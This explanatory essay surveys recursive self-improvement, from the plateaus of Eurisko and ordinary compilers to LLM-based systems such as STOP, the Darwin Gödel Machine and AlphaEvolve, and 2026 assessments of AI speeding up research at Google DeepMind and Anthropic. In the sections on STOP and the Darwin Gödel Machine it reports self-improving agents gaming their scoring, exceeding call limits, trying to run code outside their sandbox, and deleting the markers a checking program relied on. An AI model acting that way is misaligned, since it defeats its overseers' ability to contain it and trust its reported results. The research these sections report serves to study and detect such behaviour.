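General cognition, as defined at the outset, includes a program's ability to understand its own design. This makes it almost circular to explain Eurisko's plateau by a lack of general cognition. If a program counts as understanding its own design only when it can keep improving itself, the explanation just repeats that Eurisko stopped improving. The explanation is more informative if researchers can measure general cognition separately, for instance by testing the program on unrelated problems, and then predict how long its gains will last.

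The compiler plateaus because nothing in the loop may change its source code, not because it lacks general cognition. The proof that its third build must match its second does not depend on how simple its optimizations are. If its source code described a mind as capable as von Neumann's, but gave that mind only the job of translating programs the same way every time, the third build would still be identical to the second. A superoptimizer can supply some changes to the source code without understanding programs in general.

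Eurisko could make such changes, so its plateau needs a different explanation. The table lists four narrower things that each program lacked.

| What was missing | Ordinary compiler | Eurisko | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Applied a fixed list of optimizations | Wrote new heuristics, but few were useful | Programmers; superoptimizers |
| New goals | Had one fixed task | Ran out of ideas in the war game | Lenat's choice of subjects; the 1982 rule changes |
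| New representations | Kept the forms its programmers chose | Could not usefully edit its long early heuristics | Lenat and his colleagues, who divided the slots |
| Reliable evaluation | Did not test whether its output ran faster | Gave a top score to a heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries | Simulated battles; Lenat's inspections |

Some of these remedies required no general cognition. In the war game, a rule change was enough to supply new problems, and a simple simulator gave reliable results. The new slots did not make Eurisko better at understanding its own design, but people who understood that design had to devise them.

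Evaluation may be the hardest of these to supply. In 2008, the programmer Hal Finney asked Yudkowsky what would count as a better procedure for storing memories, since a new one might store them better but retrieve them worse, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh these effects by how much they helped its other work. An AI without that knowledge would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably drive most of its progress.

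That description fits Eurisko well, and it also suggests that the program stalled because it could not tell which changes to itself were improvements. This is a narrower explanation than a lack of general cognition. A program with a trustworthy test in one field might overcome the problem there and still be incompetent in every other field.

General cognition would probably have provided all four missing abilities, which is why it seems to explain the plateau so well. But researchers could have tried to supply them one at a time, for example by giving Eurisko an independent test of its heuristics and changing nothing else. If its gains had then continued for much longer, evaluation would have been the main obstacle. If every such repair had led to another early plateau, the case for general cognition would be stronger. Nobody seems to have run these experiments on Eurisko.

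### How much the two failures weigh

Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the first half of his "bottleneck or breakthrough" prediction seemed to be coming true, since AIs of the time stopped improving without outside help. People who think self-improvement eventually runs out of gains would have expected the same. The compiler and Eurisko had plateaued long before the 2008 debate, so neither side predicted these results.

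By Bayes' rule, such evidence can do little to change anyone's mind. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.

**A worked example with invented numbers.** Suppose you think the general-cognition reading and the exhaustion reading are equally likely, and that one of them is right. An ordinary compiler must plateau on either reading, so the probability is 1 in both cases and your belief stays at 50 percent. For Eurisko, you might put the chance of a plateau at 95 percent if lasting gains need general cognition and 90 percent if self-improvement exhausts itself. Your belief in the general-cognition reading then becomes:

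0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.514

Eurisko's plateau has moved you from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Someone who started at 80 percent would move to about 81.

Even this increase may be too large, because Eurisko also stopped when Lenat moved to another project. Suppose there is an even chance that his departure would have ended its progress whichever reading is right. The probabilities of a plateau under the two readings are then 97.5 and 95 percent, and your belief rises only to 50.6 percent.

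The poor historical record makes the plateaus even weaker evidence that lasting gains need general cognition. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) raised the possibility that Eurisko resembled Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around it. If Lenat's choices produced most of Eurisko's results, its plateau reveals little about self-improvement of any kind.

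More failures of the same type would not help much either, because weak programs that all level off share the same weaknesses and so are not independent tests. An informative test would be a case where the readings predict different outcomes, such as a generally capable AI with the freedom, time and computing power to redesign itself. The table gives invented probabilities for this case, again starting from an even chance.

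| Result | Chance if lasting gains need general cognition | Chance if self-improvement exhausts itself | Resulting belief in the general-cognition reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps improving | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| It levels off early | 30% | 80% | 27% |

One such test would be much stronger evidence than the compiler and Eurisko together. To interpret it, researchers would also need to record how much people had helped the AI by choosing its goals, redesigning its representations or removing its mistakes.

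## Have later self-improving programs got past the first rounds?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, can write and revise code and work on problems in many fields. Their abilities are much more general than Eurisko's, and since 2023 researchers have been using them in self-improvement loops.

In most of these loops, the model stays the same. Programmers surround it with a scaffold, a program that decides what to ask the model, runs the code the model writes and chooses among its answers. A scaffold is ordinary code, so the model can rewrite it.

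### The same loop with stronger and weaker models

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) began with a short scaffold, called an improver, that asked a model for several better versions of a program, scored them and returned the best. The improver then rewrote its own code, and each new version did the same in the next round. An improver's score depended on how well it improved solutions to a separate problem, which was to work out a hidden rule about strings of ten binary digits from examples that were sometimes wrong.

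The average score rose over the first three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 started ahead, at 65 percent against GPT-4's 61, but only three of its 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3 percent. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers made no changes to the programs they were given, which ended the progress. Mixtral's score fell more slowly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

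The loop, the goal and the scoring were the same each time, so the difference in results must have come from the model's ability. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than anything in Eurisko's record. But GPT-4 was both better at programming and more capable in general, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

The gains also carried over to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that GPT-4 had produced in four rounds and tried it on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all of them, by between 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem and 54 on a logic problem.

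The experiments with GPT-4 had some of the same scoring problems as Eurisko. One improver returned answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring program gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on how often an improver could call the model, improvers that exceeded the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. Eurisko's heuristic H59 exploited a similar weakness by getting credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

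The researchers generated 10,000 improvers with each model and counted how many tried to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. The more capable model, GPT-4, had the higher rate, at 0.42 percent compared with 0.12 percent for GPT-3.5. Adding a warning to the code did not lower the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a practical way to build one before capable language models arrived. Proving that a change to a large program will be useful is usually far too hard.

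*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a system that tests its changes instead of proving them. It improves coding agents, which are scaffolds that let a language model work on software by itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the main experiment. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

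1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that had scored well and had few offspring.
2. The parent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it.
3. The new agent tried 10 programming tasks. Promising agents went on to 50 tasks, and the best of them to 200.
4. The system added the new agent to the archive if it still worked as a coding agent, and discarded it otherwise.

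On SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained better editing tools and ways to review their own solutions, among other things.

The archive let the system return to an agent that had looked mediocre and develop better agents from it. Eurisko did not keep its weaker heuristics in use, so it had fewer chances to recover from a bad judgement.

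The researchers also tested a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agents got better at coding but the agent editing them did not. This version did worse than the full system. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at making further improvements, which means k, the return on reinvestment, was above zero. Nobody made this comparison for Eurisko's tournament fleets or its mathematics.

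The result doesn't show that k was above 1. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench averages less than 0.4 points per round, and a benchmark score can't go above 100 percent. Later tasks may be harder than earlier ones, so equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability.

The system could not change its language model, the tests, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. In Eurisko's terms, it could edit the heuristics but not the main loops. The researchers suggested making the loop editable in future work.

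The researchers found another gamed score in a separate experiment, in which they asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program used to detect such claims. The researchers noticed this by inspecting the code, much as Lenat's team had caught H59.

### Changing more of the loop

Later systems can modify several of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that this line of work is mostly a search for better scaffolds, so the underlying model still limits what the agents can do.

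One problem is how to choose which agent to improve next. An agent that codes well may still be poor at making improvements, as Zelikman and colleagues had noted of their own system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by its own performance and that of all its descendants. Ren and colleagues describe this rating, called clade-level metaproductivity, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

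Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A solves 40 percent of a set of tasks and its descendants solve about 42 percent, while agent B solves 35 percent and its descendants solve 50 percent. A system that chooses agents only by their current scores would keep modifying A, even though modifying B leads to better agents. Eurisko's Worth rating did not separate these two kinds of value, since a heuristic could earn a high rating for its results without leading to better heuristics.

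*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to improve the edits themselves. In earlier systems, an agent usually based each change on a record of its own attempt at one task, often a recent failure. Eurisko also wrote rules after single failures, though a single failure rarely reveals its cause. The Mendel Gödel Machine makes controlled comparisons between agents, modelled on Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, to find out which differences in their code affect performance. It outperformed earlier methods on both Polyglot and SWE-bench, and was more efficient. The agents became better at the whole process of tackling a task, not just at particular tasks.

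The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with the coder. The reviewer is a second agent that judges the coder's work on each Polyglot task before the full test. A better reviewer can give more useful feedback than a simple pass or fail. But because the two agents evolve together, they could also come to agree on bad solutions. The Polyglot tests guard against this because they, like Eurisko's simulated battles, remain outside the self-improvement loop.

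Hyperagents goes furthest in changing how a program improves itself, which Eurisko failed to do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, it makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and its gains extend across several domains. Language models can program well enough to make such changes useful, so Eurisko's failure to improve its own main loops does seem to have come from a lack of programming ability.

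A more cautious approach is to improve only the search and leave the coding agent unchanged. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which keeps its rules for exploring possible solutions separate from the coding agent. Dream-RSI builds simulations from records of past discoveries, uses them to test better rules, and then applies those rules to new problems. Judging new rules this way takes less work, but the simulations can only replay what earlier searches found.

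Better scaffolds don't help with every kind of task. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 system that edits all of its own Python code, went from 17 to 53 percent on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that scaffolding gave no gain over the bare model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, or on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A coding agent benefits from better tools for finding and editing files, whereas a model answering a mathematics question relies little on its scaffold.

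Ord expected this kind of plateau for an agent that can redesign everything except its own model. The plateau partly supports the exhaustion view, since there seems to be a limit to what scaffolds can add to each model. A better model could make new scaffolds worthwhile, as new slots made new heuristics worthwhile in Eurisko, but it has to come from outside the loop.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

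AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, worked on the process that produces Google's Gemini language models, which it uses itself. A user gives AlphaEvolve a program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a second program that scores the results. The Gemini models suggest edits, the scoring program tests them, and AlphaEvolve uses the best versions as the starting point for further edits.

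Google DeepMind's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to code that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. The code splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best way to split it depends on the size of the grids and the design of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the blocks that made the code 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

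Code that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If this reduced total training time by 1 percent, the code had accounted for only about 5 percent of that total. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the code's running time to zero, it would have saved only that 5 percent.

This resembles profile-guided optimization of a compiler, except that the computing time AlphaEvolve saves can go toward improving the model that supplies its ideas. Google DeepMind can use that time to train Gemini a little longer or try another experiment, and a better Gemini would then suggest better edits to AlphaEvolve.

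Its measured return was small, though, and each round takes months because it includes training a new model. People also chose the code to optimize, wrote the scoring program and decided to use the result. The table compares AlphaEvolve with two of the systems that change only scaffolds.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Judge | Rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | The language model | Scores on test problems | 3 in the main comparison | Rose with GPT-4, fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral |
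| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests and the rules for the archive | Programming benchmarks | 80 | 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench |
| AlphaEvolve, on Gemini's training code | The rule for dividing up multiplications | The rest of the training process | Automatic tests of speed and correctness | 1 | 1 percent less training time |

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

AI laboratories now run a much larger loop, in which staff use AI to design, train and test the next models. Because people remain part of it, this loop resembles the one Tyler described between programmers and their tools, except that the machines do a much bigger share of the work.

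In its safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

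By then, AI was already writing more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, according to the report's figures as cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters or more of the work rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. But around 88 percent of changes still needed a person to give repeated guidance or contribute code.

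The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the self-improvement loop runs without people. If a person must check and redirect most changes, that person's time can become the bottleneck. Researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for training runs to finish, and writing code faster doesn't speed up either.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, so his claim need not contradict the October report. AI could have helped in this way for some time without changing the overall rate of progress if other parts of the work were getting harder. Progress could also have sped up too recently to show up in the report.

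Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. More frequent releases might support the second explanation, but they don't show how much of the progress came from AI and how much from new computers. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

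Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not account for the acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

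The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The index also consists mainly of tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to score and so the easiest to improve at through training. Choosing a promising research question is much harder to score, so a laboratory could make rapid progress on the index while improving more slowly at the work that matters most for the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine's reliance on programming tests raises the same doubt on a smaller scale.

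Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence and have to trust those who saw it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Its assessment is more independent than Lenat's account of his own program.

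Anthropic has also warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the warning from the company's S-1, the document a business files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI.

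Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is very close to it, but the confidence interval includes values on both sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a lower bar.

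Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's results consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying. But both companies have an interest in appearing successful, so their statements are not strong independent confirmation, and Google DeepMind reported a steady trend over much of the same period. The laboratories may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things.

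### Will the acceleration continue?

A laboratory that doubles its pace has not necessarily started a runaway process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory's index used to rise by 10 points a year and AI has raised this to 20. If AI's help stays at that level, the index will keep rising by 20 points a year, and the gain in speed will have happened only once. If instead every 20 points of progress doubles the pace again, the next 20 points will take six months and the 20 after that three months. The record up to now would look the same in both cases.

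We can't tell from METR's figure alone which is happening. We also can't use it to calculate r, the ratio that determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down, because Anthropic's computing power and human effort also contributed to the results.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use METR's estimates to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

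They stress that this effect is much larger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If going twice as fast takes four times the research effort, as in the earlier example of Jones's equation, then going 1.7 times as fast takes 2.9 times the effort.

The forecasters use several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

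| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
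| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because several of the methods start from the same company's data and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group's final forecast. METR said it would not be surprised if the recent pace turned out to be 1.3 times the old one, in which case several of the estimates would be later.

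Most of the simple methods also don't assume that each improvement speeds up the next. The straight-line method gives 2027 for a superhuman researcher even if automation adds no further speed. A laboratory could therefore build such a system with a k well below 1, as long as people and new computers kept supplying the rest of the progress. Its arrival would raise the level of ability in the loop, which Yudkowsky's argument requires, but would not by itself prove that the next rounds of improvement would be larger.

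The full model includes feedback and gives the earliest date. When the forecasters also require the model to have AI speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026, its predicted dates move later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November. If both figures are right, the rise would still be evidence of compounding. But two points aren't enough to establish the shape of a curve, and one of them depends on METR's rough guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

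The model had also failed an important test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The forecasters concluded that the model had been too slow, but they have not yet settled on an explanation. A surprise that large could also mean that the 1.7 figure is too high.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings show no strong diminishing returns so far, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that the laboratories could still run into a bottleneck.

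The next few generations of models should provide much better evidence than the first. If a laboratory's pace keeps rising while its computing power and staff grow no faster than before, the exhaustion view will be harder to defend for this loop. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, AI will have given research a large boost without starting a runaway process, and Yudkowsky's claim that such systems must either level off or break through will look weaker.

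Researchers may have trouble telling these outcomes apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.
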